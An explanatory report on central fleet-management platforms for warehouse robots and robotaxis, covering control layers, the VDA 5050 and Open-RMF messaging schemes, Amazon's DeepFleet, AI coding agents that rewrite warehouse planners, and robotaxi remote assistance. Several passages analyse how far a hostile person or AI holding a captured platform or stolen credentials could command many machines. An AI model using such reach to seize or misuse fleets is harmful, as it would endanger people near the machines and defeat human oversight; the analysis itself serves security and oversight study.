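# Central fleet-management platforms as single control points for robots, robotaxis and drones

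## What a fleet platform controls and what stays on the machine

A fleet-management platform is software that monitors, updates, commands or assigns tasks to many robots or vehicles from one place. Warehouse robots, driverless taxis and commercial drones often work under such a platform. The machines' maker or operator runs it. The machines send it their positions and receive jobs, maps and often software from it.

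*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division on AI models that forecast how warehouse robots will move, reports hundreds of thousands of robots in the company's warehouses. That total does not show how many robots one system commands, because it covers hundreds of warehouses and the paper treats each floor as a separate fleet. A "centralized coordinator" issues the robots' tasks, and each robot can only drive forward some number of positions, turn, load or unload, or wait.

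An order from a server reaches a machine's actuators (the parts that act on the physical world, such as motors, wheels, arms, rotors or blades) only through a chain of software and circuits, much of which usually sits inside the machine. The part inside the machine is called on-board control, and it consists of the software and safety circuits that steer, brake and avoid collisions without outside help. The existence of a central platform therefore doesn't settle how many machines a company, a government, an intruder or an AI could command by holding it, or which orders those machines would carry out.

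Command reach here means how many machines one system or account can command at once, and which commands they will obey. A single control point is a system or account from which someone can command many machines. The evidence on how far command reach extends includes technical documents, company disclosures, fleet counts, outages, security tests and comparisons of system designs, as well as arguments about what a hostile person or AI could do with a captured platform.

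### One job, from order to movement

*Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues, 2025) describes six robots that carry mufflers from a pre-assembly area to the assembly line at a Volvo truck factory. The robots make up to 130 trips a day, each about 150 meters, through traffic that includes pedestrians and manually driven vehicles. The paper defines a task as τ = [A, B, T_A, T_B], which gives a start location, an end location and a time window for arriving at each.

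A scheduling layer first picks a robot and a route. It can plan the robot's whole working day. In *A traffic management system for large and heterogeneous vehicles* (2026), every vehicle gets a task list that mixes pallet deliveries with trips back to the charger. The schedule is only a nominal plan, because no one can know hours ahead where a forklift will be. A second layer decides what to do over the next few minutes, such as whether to overtake the vehicle in front or stop. A third plans the exact motion for the next few seconds, and a feedback controller on the robot drives the motors to follow it.

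Designers differ on where central control ends and the machine's own control begins. *Combining High Level Scheduling and Low Level Control* (Roselli, Zhang and Åkesson, 2025) puts the division just below the schedule. A central scheduler produces a timetable of when each robot should reach each point on its route. The robot's own planner then sets its speed, roughly the distance to the next point divided by the time left, up to the robot's maximum. The robot's controller turns that speed into motion that avoids obstacles and other robots. In a simulation with ten robots on a factory-like map, the vast majority of arrivals were within a second of the timetable. With a simpler controller that ignored other robots, robots collided when two were due at an intersection at about the same time.

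Safety circuits come last in the chain of control and can override everything above them. Omron's *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual* covers a factory robot with four emergency-stop buttons on its sides. Pressing one brings the robot to a controlled stop under motor power, then cuts power to the motors. A person must fix the problem and restart the robot by hand. The stop is milder when something enters the zone that the robot's safety laser monitors. The robot halts, waits at least two seconds and looks for a way around. If it finds none, it fails the job and waits for the fleet manager to assign another. The *LD Platform Peripherals Guide* explains that the safety system on a related model is independent of the robot's control firmware but reports faults to it.

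When a driverless car cannot safely continue, its usual fallback is to stop or pull over, which is called a minimal-risk stop. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that an immediate halt can itself be the hazard for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load.

### The layers at which a center can act

Dispatch means telling a machine which task to do and where to go. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints from the "dynamic driving task", which it defines as the real-time work of steering, braking, watching the road and planning maneuvers. A car can therefore do all of its own driving without helping to decide where it goes. A dispatch order doesn't need split-second timing, and its effects play out over minutes or hours. The machine can refuse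 an order it physically can't carry out, as the Omron robot does when its path is blocked, but it is much less able to refuse because the task is a bad one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the general point that dependable control cannot determine whether a high-level objective is appropriate or authorized.

Traffic rules and maps affect many machines at once. Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds. Local emergency officials can also close an area electronically, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of getting the message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The technical delay may be far shorter than this legal deadline. In warehouses,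 the newest version of VDA 5050, a German message standard for mobile robots, lets a control center require explicit authorization for certain zones while the robot plans its own detailed route, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. A machine has little opportunity to reject a closure, because it plans its route with the closed zone as a given. If the map wrongly showed a wall as open floor, the on-board sensors should still stop the robot before it hit the wall.

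Remote assistance is advice or confirmation from a distant person, which the vehicle's software can accept or reject. *Advice, not control* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the fullest account of it. Waymo's assistants do not watch cars continuously. They answer requests from a car's software, which "can decide to use or reject" the answer. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for American centers and 250 for those abroad, not including the time the assistant needed to look and think.

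That is the company's own description, but others describe the role similarly. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven American operators in 2026, describes it as giving approvals and clarifications to a system that remains responsible for the driving. Under California's definition, a remote assistant's advice can include revised goals or tasks for the vehicle, and an alert that it needs to fall back to a minimal-risk stop. An assistant might therefore redirect a car, or get it to pull over, without steering it. The British standards body BSI (2023) also allows revised goals, but excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance.

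In remote driving, a distant person directly steers, brakes or moves the machine. Network delay affects every steering correction, so this layer has to act within fractions of a second. It also leaves the machine the least room to reject commands, since BSI's March 2022 definition gave the remote driver authority to overrule the automated system. Waymo says its service does not rely on remote drivers, but *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, mentions a narrow exception in which only a response team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle.

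The term "assistance" has no settled meaning, so two companies that both use it may mean different powers. A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported, but GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists remote assistance among the items that the original versions did not address.

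An over-the-air update is new software or settings that a machine receives over a network. Updates don't need millisecond timing and can go out slowly and in stages, but they can change a machine more deeply than the platform's other controls. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model trained in the cloud can change how a machine turns observations into actions even where the low-level controller stays local. Much of what lets a vehicle reject an assistant's advice is also software that an update could rewrite. What a machine can refuse in an update depends on checks built in beforehand. Ali and colleagues want every system to keep a certified way to reject, contain or roll back an unsafe update. A separate safety circuit such as Omron's may be beyond the reach of an ordinary update, but a user manual is not enough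 to confirm that.

Accounts and credentials affect a machine only through the other layers they give access to, so they take effect as quickly as those layers do. Authentication checks who is sending a command, and authorization checks whether that person may command this particular machine. A well-built machine rejects a command that fails either check, but it has no obvious way to reject one from a thief using a genuine password. Ali and colleagues list compromised credentials, along with cloud outages and unsafe model updates, among the failures that can affect physical behavior.

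### Why fast control stays on board

A controller works in a loop: it senses, computes, acts and senses again. If the computing happens on a distant server, the whole round trip has to fit inside one turn of the loop. Ali and colleagues write the condition as

τ_sense + τ_up + τ_solve + τ_down + τ_apply ≤ T_s

where the terms on the left are the times for sensing, sending data up, solving the problem, sending the answer down and applying it, and T_s is the deadline. For balancing a drone or controlling a robot's joint, T_s can be a few milliseconds. The condition also has to hold almost every time, since an average says nothing about the one late message that arrives after the pedestrian does.

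Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds, so a round trip takes about 300 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 4 meters. From the centers abroad, the round trip takes half a second and the car travels nearly 7 meters. About half the messages take longer than the median, and these figures include no time for anyone to make a decision. Ali and colleagues conclude that collision avoidance, emergency stopping, stabilization and motor control should generally stay on the machine or very near it. A server whose messages arrive late can still be useful if it sends reference routes or limits that a local controller refines.

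Scheduling, by contrast, is better suited to the central platform. A plan that covers hours can arrive a second late without harm. Scheduling also needs information that no single robot has. For example, two robots that meet head-on in a narrow aisle get stuck, and preventing this requires knowing both routes in advance. The computation is also demanding. According to Brorsson and colleagues, solving routes and schedules as one problem is practical only for a few robots and a map of a few dozen points, and larger fleets need shortcuts that don't guarantee the best answer.

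This division is a strong design convention, but designers can choose another. The Volvo team deliberately moved more of the control off the robots to make them cheap. Servers in the factory plan the motions and send them over Wi-Fi, and each robot keeps only its motor controllers, a count of its own wheel movements, a short-range radar and a bumper that triggers emergency braking. Brorsson and colleagues also cite a demonstration in which the entire navigation software ran on nearby servers over a 5G link. A private network covering a short distance makes it much easier to deliver commands on time, so the center can send commands that the robots carry out within seconds.

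### Control points and points of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it, whether or not it can command anything. The 15 ceiling cameras in the Volvo factory are a good example. Servers use their pictures to locate the robots and any obstacles, and the robots have no cameras or laser scanners of their own. If the whole camera system failed, the planner would lose track of both robots and obstacles, and deliveries would presumably stop. Losing one camera would affect only the area it covers, about 60 square meters. The cameras issue no orders, so a person who controlled them could not simply dispatch a robot. False pictures might still mislead the planner, however, so the distinction between a point of failure and a point of control is slightly less clear than the definitions suggest.

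By contrast, when an update server fails, the cars can keep driving on the software they already have, but someone who captures the server could attack every car that accepts its updates. An outage therefore shows what a fleet depends on, but may show nothing about who could command it.

A common-cause failure is one in which many machines fail together because they share a server, network, software version or credential. A bad update can cause one without an attacker. Some designs avoid the shared center. Bezerra, Tadokoro and Ohno (2026), in *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration*, describe swarms in which each robot communicates directly with its neighbors, which makes them more robust to single points of failure but tightly limits computing, bandwidth and real-time reliability.

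### Cloud, on-premises and air-gapped control

Platforms also differ in how connected they are to outside networks. A cloud platform runs in remote data centers, which the machines or their site reach over a network. An on-premises platform runs on the site's own computers, with or without an outside connection. An air-gapped platform runs on computers with no outside network connection, so someone has to bring in new software by hand. These arrangements differ more in degree than in kind. An on-premises server with a permanent support link to its vendor is closer to a cloud platform than its location suggests, and an air-gapped site still has an internal network because the robots need one to receive orders.

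Brorsson and colleagues' technical description leaves unclear whether Volvo's servers have any network connection outside the factory. It says they run in an "air-tight factory environment" and also "in the normal factory network". The distance between a control center and its machines also doesn't show how much the center controls. Volvo's servers plan every motion of six robots in the same factory, while some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and send the cars advice.

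## How warehouse and service-robot platforms direct their machines

Message standards are the most exact evidence of what a fleet platform can order, because they define each command and what the robot must do in response. One such standard, VDA 5050, lets a single platform run robots from several makers. VDA, the German car industry's association, and VDMA, which represents machine builders, wrote the current version, 3.0.0, *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (VDA, 2026). The standard's three main message types (orders, state reports and immediate actions) were already in version 2.1.0 (VDA, 2024). The standard is voluntary, so it shows what a compliant platform can order, not what happens in any given warehouse.

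### The messages of VDA 5050

The platform and the robots communicate through a broker, a server that passes each message to the machines that subscribe to its topic. An order describes a route as a list of nodes (points on the floor) and edges (the connections between them). The platform marks each node and edge as released or unreleased. The robot must travel the released part, which VDA calls the base, and must not enter the unreleased part, the horizon. The platform can therefore release the route one stretch at a time as traffic allows. An order can also attach actions to nodes, such as picking up a load at a given height, so the platform controls the robot's lifting gear as well as its movement.

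The robot reports back with a state message at least every 30 seconds and whenever something relevant changes. Each message lists the nodes still ahead, along with the robot's load, errors, operating mode and safety-system status.

The standard defines "instant actions", which a robot carries out without waiting to reach a node. Every robot must support pausing, resuming and cancelling an order. Depending on the robot, the platform can also shut it down, switch its map or overwrite its recorded position.

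Suppose a robot at node A has a crate to carry through B and set down at C. The operator wants to hold the robot at B for a while and then cancels the job.

| Step | Message from the platform | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 1234, update 0. A, B and the edge between them are released. C and the edge leading to it are not. | Accepts the order, since it already stands at A, and reports B and C as still ahead |
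| 2 | None | Drives toward B and may signal that its released route is running short |
| 3 | None | Reaches B, stops there and reports only C as still ahead |
| 4 | Immediate action: cancel order 1234 | Reports the drop-off at C as failed, clears the rest of the route and becomes idle |
| 5 | A late update to order 1234 that releases C | Rejects the update with a warning, because the order no longer exists |

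If the platform had sent the update before cancelling, the robot would have driven on to C. If the cancellation had come while the robot was between A and B, a robot that plans its own path would have had to stop as soon as possible, while one that follows fixed lines could have continued to the next node. Either type first finishes any action that can't be interrupted.

The platform can therefore stop a robot by sending nothing. A robot that loses its connection also finishes the released stretch and then waits, so releasing longer stretches makes traffic smoother but lets robots travel further without contact. Revoking an order is harder because wireless messages can get lost. For that reason, VDA doesn't allow changes to a released stretch and calls even cancellation unreliable. An operator who notices a hostile order can't be sure of revoking it over the network and may need someone on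 the floor to stop the robot by hand.

The standard also lists cases in which a robot must reject an order, such as when the order is malformed, refers to an unknown map, requires a lift beyond the robot's reach, or contains a node the robot can't get to. These checks all concern whether the robot can carry out the order, not whether the job makes sense or who requested it. A robot also rejects a new order while it is still working on another, but the platform can get around this by cancelling the old order first.

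People at the robot can override the platform to some extent. Switching the robot to manual mode clears its order, and the platform must then stop sending new ones. A hardware pause button may give less protection than it appears to, because the platform's resume command can restart the paused robot if the site has configured it to allow this. After an emergency stop, however, a person has to restart Omron's factory robot by hand.

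Version 3.0 gives more freedom to robots that plan their own paths, but the platform keeps most of its influence. It can mark out ten types of zone on the floor. Some zones bar robots or cap their speed, and others set a direction of travel or require permission to enter. Only the platform may change the zones. If it withdraws permission while a robot is inside a zone, the robot stops, continues or leaves, depending on how the platform defined the zone. But not every robot can process zones, and each has to declare which types it supports.

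### Coordinating fleets from different makers

VDA 5050 assumes that a single fleet control gives the orders, but many buildings don't have one. *RODEO* (Groshev and Castelló Ferrer, 2026) describes organizations that use cleaning, delivery and security robots from different vendors, whose proprietary central systems don't communicate with each other. Open-RMF is open-source software for such buildings. The Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF) publishes its documentation, including a *Frequently Asked Questions* page that gives one reason vendors keep their systems apart: a vendor that must guarantee its own uptime may see sharing computers with another vendor as an unacceptable liability.

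Open-RMF leaves each vendor's fleet manager in place and connects it to the shared system through a program called a fleet adapter. Each fleet reports its robots' planned paths and timing. A central database, the traffic schedule, stores these plans and checks them for conflicts. Two plans conflict when the space one robot will occupy overlaps with the space another needs to keep clear around itself.

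OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* describes how fleets negotiate when their robots' planned paths conflict. The schedule notifies the fleets involved, and each proposes its preferred path and paths that would accommodate the others. A fleet that can't accommodate a proposal rejects it and supplies alternatives, usually between 10 and 200. A separate judge program then picks a combination. By default it treats all robots equally and chooses the combination that causes the least total delay, but whoever installs the system can replace it with a judge that always favors, for example, an emergency delivery. If negotiations fail repeatedly, the robots may end up in a real deadlock, but a solution is much easier to find once they are standing still.

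*The State of Open RMF*, a 2024 ROSCon presentation, describes assigning tasks by auction. When several kinds of robot can do a job, they bid for it and the lowest bid wins.

How far Open-RMF can command a fleet depends on what the vendor allows. OSRF distinguishes four levels:

- Under full control, Open-RMF chooses the path of each robot.
- Under traffic-light control, it can only pause and resume robots.
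- A read-only fleet reports its positions and plans but accepts no commands.
- A fleet with no interface can't take part at all.

A shared space can have at most one read-only fleet, because two would have no way to make room for each other. OSRF's *Read-only Fleet Integration* says this level of integration is mainly for older systems whose designers did not anticipate third parties commanding the robots.

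Open-RMF therefore can't override a vendor's choice of path at the two middle levels. The adapter has to work with whatever paths the vendor's fleet manager chooses, mxgrey explains in the forum thread *Vda5050 (#23)*. For traffic-light robots, the vendor also has to handle doors and elevators, according to another forum thread, *Feature and limitation of traffic-light adapter*. Even under full control, the robot itself steers around obstacles such as furniture.

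Someone who took control of Open-RMF in a building with all three compatible kinds of fleet could reroute the fleet under full control, stop another, and give no orders to the third. They could also open doors through the first fleet, because its adapter sends door commands as robots approach. Open-RMF adds a control point but doesn't replace the vendors' own fleet managers, which would still command their robots. Taking over one of those managers might also give access to robots in other buildings.

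Groshev and Castelló Ferrer try to replace a vendor's central system with programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can alter. The programs match tasks to robots and pay for completed work. They tested the design for three days in a university lab with one robot that collected trash. Checking the proof of a finished job took about a minute, which is acceptable for assigning chores but far too slow for directing traffic. One local server did all the checking, so the prototype was still partly centralized.

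### Why hundreds of robots need a coordinator

Researchers call the routing problem multi-agent path finding. In its simplest form, the floor is a grid and time moves in steps. At each step every robot either moves to a neighboring cell or waits. If x_i(t) is the cell that robot i occupies at time t, a plan for any two robots i and j has to satisfy two conditions:

x_i(t) ≠ x_j(t)

not both x_i(t+1) = x_j(t) and x_j(t+1) = x_i(t)

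The first constraint keeps two robots out of the same cell, and the second stops them from swapping cells, which would mean driving through each other. Each robot has up to five options per step, so 100 robots have up to 5^100, or about 10^70, combinations of moves in a single step. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so large fleets use plans that are good but not necessarily optimal.

In *Late Autumn*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how layout makes real warehouse floors difficult for robots. They modeled the floor of an existing automated warehouse. Three of the six authors work at Symbotic, which makes warehouse robot systems. Of the floor's 691 free cells, 470 lie in corridors one robot wide, and a single cell joins the two halves of the building. A robot that stops in a corridor to pick up a case blocks every robot behind it.

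Central planning can ease these jams. One rule in the study gave priority to robots leaving a corridor, so those entering had to back out. It added 0.09 to 0.14 completed tasks per time step to a starting rate of 1.23. Another rule took account of blocked corridors when assigning jobs and added 0.12 to 0.28. Such rules help more when robots are crowded. The improved planners kept 25 to 43 percent of their gain when Tang and colleagues cut the fleet from 100 robots to 60, and 64 to 110 percent when the fleet had 150.

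These figures compare one central planner with another, so they do not measure what central planning gains over robots that plan alone. They show that the same robots on the same floor can do much more work when the software coordinates them better. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026), a paper on warehouse layouts, points out that many simple models of warehouse performance assume robots never get in each other's way, so they can't predict congestion collapse, in which traffic jams reduce the output of the whole floor.

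The best way to coordinate robots also differs between sites. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (2026), by researchers at Amazon Robotics, studies settings that control how a robot extracts a shelf from storage. Each setting acts locally, but its effects spread across the floor over time. The best values depend on the number of robots, the amount of work, the size of the floor and how densely the shelves are packed, so values that suit one floor may not suit another. This fits with Amazon treating each floor as its own fleet, but it doesn't show that the floors are independent, since a single team could still set the values for all of them.

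### What Amazon tested in DeepFleet

Amazon has tried to learn traffic patterns from data instead of simulating them. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, accurately simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing, and the fleet already uses all its available computing time to improve its plans. A trained model can predict traffic much faster.

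The *DeepFleet* paper compares four such models. All were trained on records of real robots in Amazon's warehouses, including each robot's position, heading, destination and load. The records cover storage floors, where robots carry shelves to workers, and sortation floors, where they carry packages to chutes. The models differ mainly in how much of the floor they use as input and how they represent it.

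The robot-centric model predicts each robot's next action from the 30 robots, 100 floor markers and 100 objects nearest to it. A separate program then applies the predicted actions, and a robot waits if another robot has already reserved the cells it needs. The robot-floor model also predicts each robot's next action, but from the state of every robot and the entire floor. The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each cell is a pixel, and predicts the next picture much as a video model would. The graph-floor model represents cells as points in a network and the permitted moves between them as links. It passes information along those links, so more distant parts of the floor can affect a prediction.

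The researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that they had kept out of the training. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds of movement, and the researchers compared its predictions with what the robots did. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Parameters | Training data, robot-hours | Position error, meters | Load and unload timing error | Congestion delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
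| Robot-centric | 97 million | about 5 million | 8.68 | 14.91 | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | about 700,000 | 16.11 | 6.53 | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | about 3 million | 25.02 | 48.29 | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | about 2 million | 10.75 | 21.35 | 14.22% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted and real paths after the researchers line them up in time as well as possible, so it forgives a robot that takes the right path slightly early or late. The congestion measure starts from the share of travel time that robots lose to each other:

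(t_total − t_free) / t_total

Here t_total is the real travel time and t_free is what it would be if robots could pass through each other. The error is relative, so if robots lose 20 percent of their time to congestion, an error of 3.4 percent means the model predicts a loss of about 19.3 or 20.7 percent.

The robot-centric model did best on most measures. Its average position error of almost nine meters is too large for steering a robot, but its congestion forecast was close, which is probably more useful to a traffic planner. The image-floor model failed badly, predicting that robots would jump across the floor from one second to the next. The designs are hard to compare from the table alone because the models differ greatly in size and training data, but the two models built around local interactions did well with far fewer parameters than the others. This suggests that much of the traffic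 on a floor depends on what nearby robots are doing, although predicting traffic from local information is easier than controlling it that way.

The researchers also trained the robot-centric and graph-floor models at several sizes and found that both improved with more data and computing power. For the graph-floor model, they estimated that a version with about a billion parameters should train on roughly 6.6 million recorded episodes, which would take a few weeks on a small cluster of computers.

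None of these tests measured travel time. The well-known 10 percent figure comes from Amazon, which announced in June 2025 that DeepFleet "will coordinate the movement of robots" across its network and improve the fleet's travel time by 10 percent. Amazon gave no baseline or method and didn't say how many floors the figure covers. Amazon Science later described the gain as 10 percent more "efficiency" and wrote that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots. But the same article says that the team is using the models to predict congestion at first, and that assigning robots to tasks is a longer-term goal. The 10 percent gain may well be real, but the paper does not support it, and Amazon's accounts leave it unclear whether DeepFleet was issuing orders or only informing the software that does.

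### Where the controlling software runs

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that Amazon built and trained DeepFleet on SageMaker AI, an AWS service. The DeepFleet paper and the two announcements don't state whether the software that dispatches the robots runs in each warehouse, in a cloud or in both. If Amazon installs the same centrally trained model at many sites, a fault or deliberate change in that model could affect all of them, even if each warehouse has its own dispatch server.

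It is also unclear where Symbotic runs its live planner. In Tang and colleagues' tests, each run of the original planner with 100 robots took about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary server. A computer in the warehouse or in a nearby data center could easily handle that, so the amount of computing doesn't show where the live planner runs.

InOrbit sells cloud-based software for managing robots. *Announcing RMF Fleet Adapter for InOrbit* describes an adapter that lets Open-RMF direct robots under full control through InOrbit's platform. A building that uses the adapter could run Open-RMF on its own computers and still depend on the cloud for every order. VDA 5050 permits both local and cloud brokers, so knowing that a platform follows it is not enough to tell whether its orders pass through a cloud.

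### AI agents that rewrite the planner

AI coding agents produced the improved planners in *Late Autumn*. Tang and colleagues gave each agent the planner's code and a simulated version of the warehouse, and let it change almost anything about how the planner assigned jobs and chose paths. The agents could not alter the map or the workload, and a separate computer scored their work on test runs they couldn't see. The team ran six campaigns of 100 scored attempts each, using two Claude models and two GPT models. Throughput rose by 22 to 60 percent. The gains mostly carried over to another layout, but they shrank to 10 percent or less when most of the work shifted to outbound deliveries. Under that workload, the planners from the GPT models did worse than the original.

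Human review was an important part of the design, and the agents worked in steps small enough for an expert to check one at a time. Their final changes totaled 700 to 2,400 lines. Reviewers found problems that did not show up in the scores, including a planner that could exceed its one-second time limit. They also confirmed that no successful step had altered the simulator code that checks every move for collisions. As long as that check stays in place, a bad change can slow the simulated warehouse but can't make its robots collide.

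Tang and colleagues have not yet run any of these changes on physical robots, though they plan to. Their agents proposed code and did not send orders to working machines. Such agents could still have a lot of power, because a change to a site's planner affects every robot on the floor. DeepFleet and *Late Autumn* both show AI moving closer to the center of fleet control, but neither is evidence that a product on the market lets an AI agent command a fleet. If one did, the robots would have no obvious way to detect it, because a VDA 5050 order looks the same whether a person, a conventional scheduler or an AI agent chose the task.

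### Who can send the commands

The documents are weakest on who can use these powers. VDA leaves cybersecurity out of its standard and expects each site to protect the messages by configuring its message broker. It recommends encrypted connections and a separate key for each robot, but warns that a robot can't verify who sent an immediate action. One of those actions tells the robot to download and install new certificates and keys, so someone who can send commands may also be able to change the robot's credentials.

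In the suggested addressing scheme, each robot has its own topic, which contains the maker's name and the robot's serial number. Each order therefore goes to a single robot, but a script can still send the same order to a thousand topics. How many robots it can reach depends on which topics the broker lets its account write to. The standard allows a site to restrict each maker's account to that maker's robots, or to give a single account access to the entire fleet. A stolen password would be far more dangerous with the second arrangement.

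The people with access could include the site's staff, the robot makers' support teams, a cloud provider and the contractors who installed the system. A standard or product manual can't show which of them hold working credentials, or whether anyone removed the contractors' accounts after installation. Records may not settle these questions after an incident either. Groshev and Castelló Ferrer point out that robots' logs are usually stored on a vendor's server or the robot's own disk, often in a form that someone can alter or delete.

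## What robotaxi companies disclose about their operations centers

Robotaxi companies mostly design their own fleet-management systems, and outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose about them. Warehouse robots, by contrast, often receive commands in a published message format, so anyone can look up which commands a fleet platform may send.

Much of what robotaxi companies have disclosed about their operations centers comes from an investigation by Senator Edward Markey. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven American companies: May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and the driverless-truck company Aurora. In March his office published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), along with the companies' replies, in a file that opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). The replies are the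 companies' own accounts. Markey's staff sent follow-up questions, but their report doesn't mention visiting any operations center.

A company may have the power to advise one car, move one car, or change how the whole fleet behaves. Markey asked about remote assistance, so the letters describe help for single cars in detail but contain little about fleet-wide commands. Evidence on those commands comes mostly from recalls, service suspensions and California's rules for emergencies.

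### What the companies answered and withheld

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars get help from a remote person. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential, Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies", and Tesla left the question out of its reply. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now. It gave no totals, so the percentages show that the kind of help its cars need has changed, but not whether the amount has.

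Waymo wrote that requests per mile have fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. Its staffing also limits agent time to an average of less than two minutes per trip, including time spent waiting for requests or arranging tows. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was providing more than 400,000 trips a week at the time. Waymo also wrote that a typical exchange lasts seconds, so trips could average several exchanges or hardly any.

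Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles, but its totals of about 70 agents and 3,000 cars imply one agent for every 43 cars. The number of cars on the road per agent was probably lower, because some cars are always charging or parked. The ratio may also have changed since February, as a June recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The other six companies gave Markey no headcount, so their ratios cannot be estimated this way.

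Waymo's agents work from a shared pool. When a car requests help, software matches the request with an agent trained to handle it, and the agent returns to the pool afterward. Each agent helps one car at a time, though possibly a great many over a shift, so the ratio of one agent for every 43 cars doesn't mean that one agent can command 43 cars. If one center fails, the software reassigns its work to another, which protects the service against a local outage. Reassigning work helps less when many cars need help at once, as happened during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025.

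The companies' figures for network delay, as Markey's office reported them, vary widely:

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst-case delay |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, American centers | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Not reported |
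| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

Waymo's figures are medians, and the others may not be, so small differences in the table mean little. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it knew of no research or federal standard that sets a limit for advice. Delay probably matters much less for advice. Waymo said a request takes "a matter of seconds" to answer on average, and the agent presumably spends most of that time looking and deciding. The street can change in that time, and the extra tenth of a second when the agent is in the Philippines adds little to the risk.

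Markey was more critical, concluding from the range of figures that each company has set its own safety threshold because no regulator has set one. When he published the report, he asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate. He also announced plans for a law covering delays, where remote staff work and what qualifications they need.

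### Advising one car

Waymo's agents do anything from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A Motional agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pickup area. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that even if an agent had an outdated picture, its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo described a car that put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The company wrote that it checks every software release to make sure its cars refuse unsafe paths.

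A case in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on the broader claim. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, gave a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. After three other vehicles drove past the bus, the car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five human drivers at the scene also passed the bus.

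The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the car had stopped on its own and started moving again after a person gave it a wrong answer.

This is consistent with Waymo's narrower claim that its cars refuse unsafe paths. The lane past the bus was apparently clear, so a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong. The agent had answered a question that the car's software couldn't settle, rather than suggesting a path, and the software has little basis for rejecting such an answer. On-board control may therefore protect well against advice that would cause an immediate collision but poorly against false information about the car's surroundings.

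An ordinary human mistake seems more likely than either explanation Markey's office asked about, that the agent lacked an American driver's license or saw an outdated picture. Hiring rules can reduce such mistakes but not eliminate them. The office was worried about Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of the remote workforce and need only a local license, but this agent was in Michigan. A 150-millisecond delay would hardly hide a stopped bus with its arms out.

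The companies generally reply to such worries that the car's software remains responsible for driving and can do without the advice. Waymo also cites a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, whose auditors spent several days at one of its remote-assistance sites. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that its practices meet an industry standard for assistance, as opposed to remote driving. The audit is an outside check on whether agents drive the cars, but Waymo's summary of it doesn't include how often agents give wrong answers or how often cars reject them.

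Markey had also asked for every crash, disengagement or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported no such crashes or near misses. Waymo, writing five weeks after the Austin incident, treated the information as confidential.

An intruder with a stolen agent account would have fairly narrow reach. Waymo and Tesla both require remote staff to log in using multi-factor authentication with a hardware device. Waymo limits each account to the tools its holder has trained for, and Tesla's staff can connect only to cars that internal software assigns to them. But these limits depend on central software, so they would do little to stop someone who controlled that software. Markey's security question covered only the link between the cars and remote assistance. The letters don't show which accounts can send a software update or change a rule for the whole fleet, though these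 matter far more for command reach than agent accounts do.

### Moving one car

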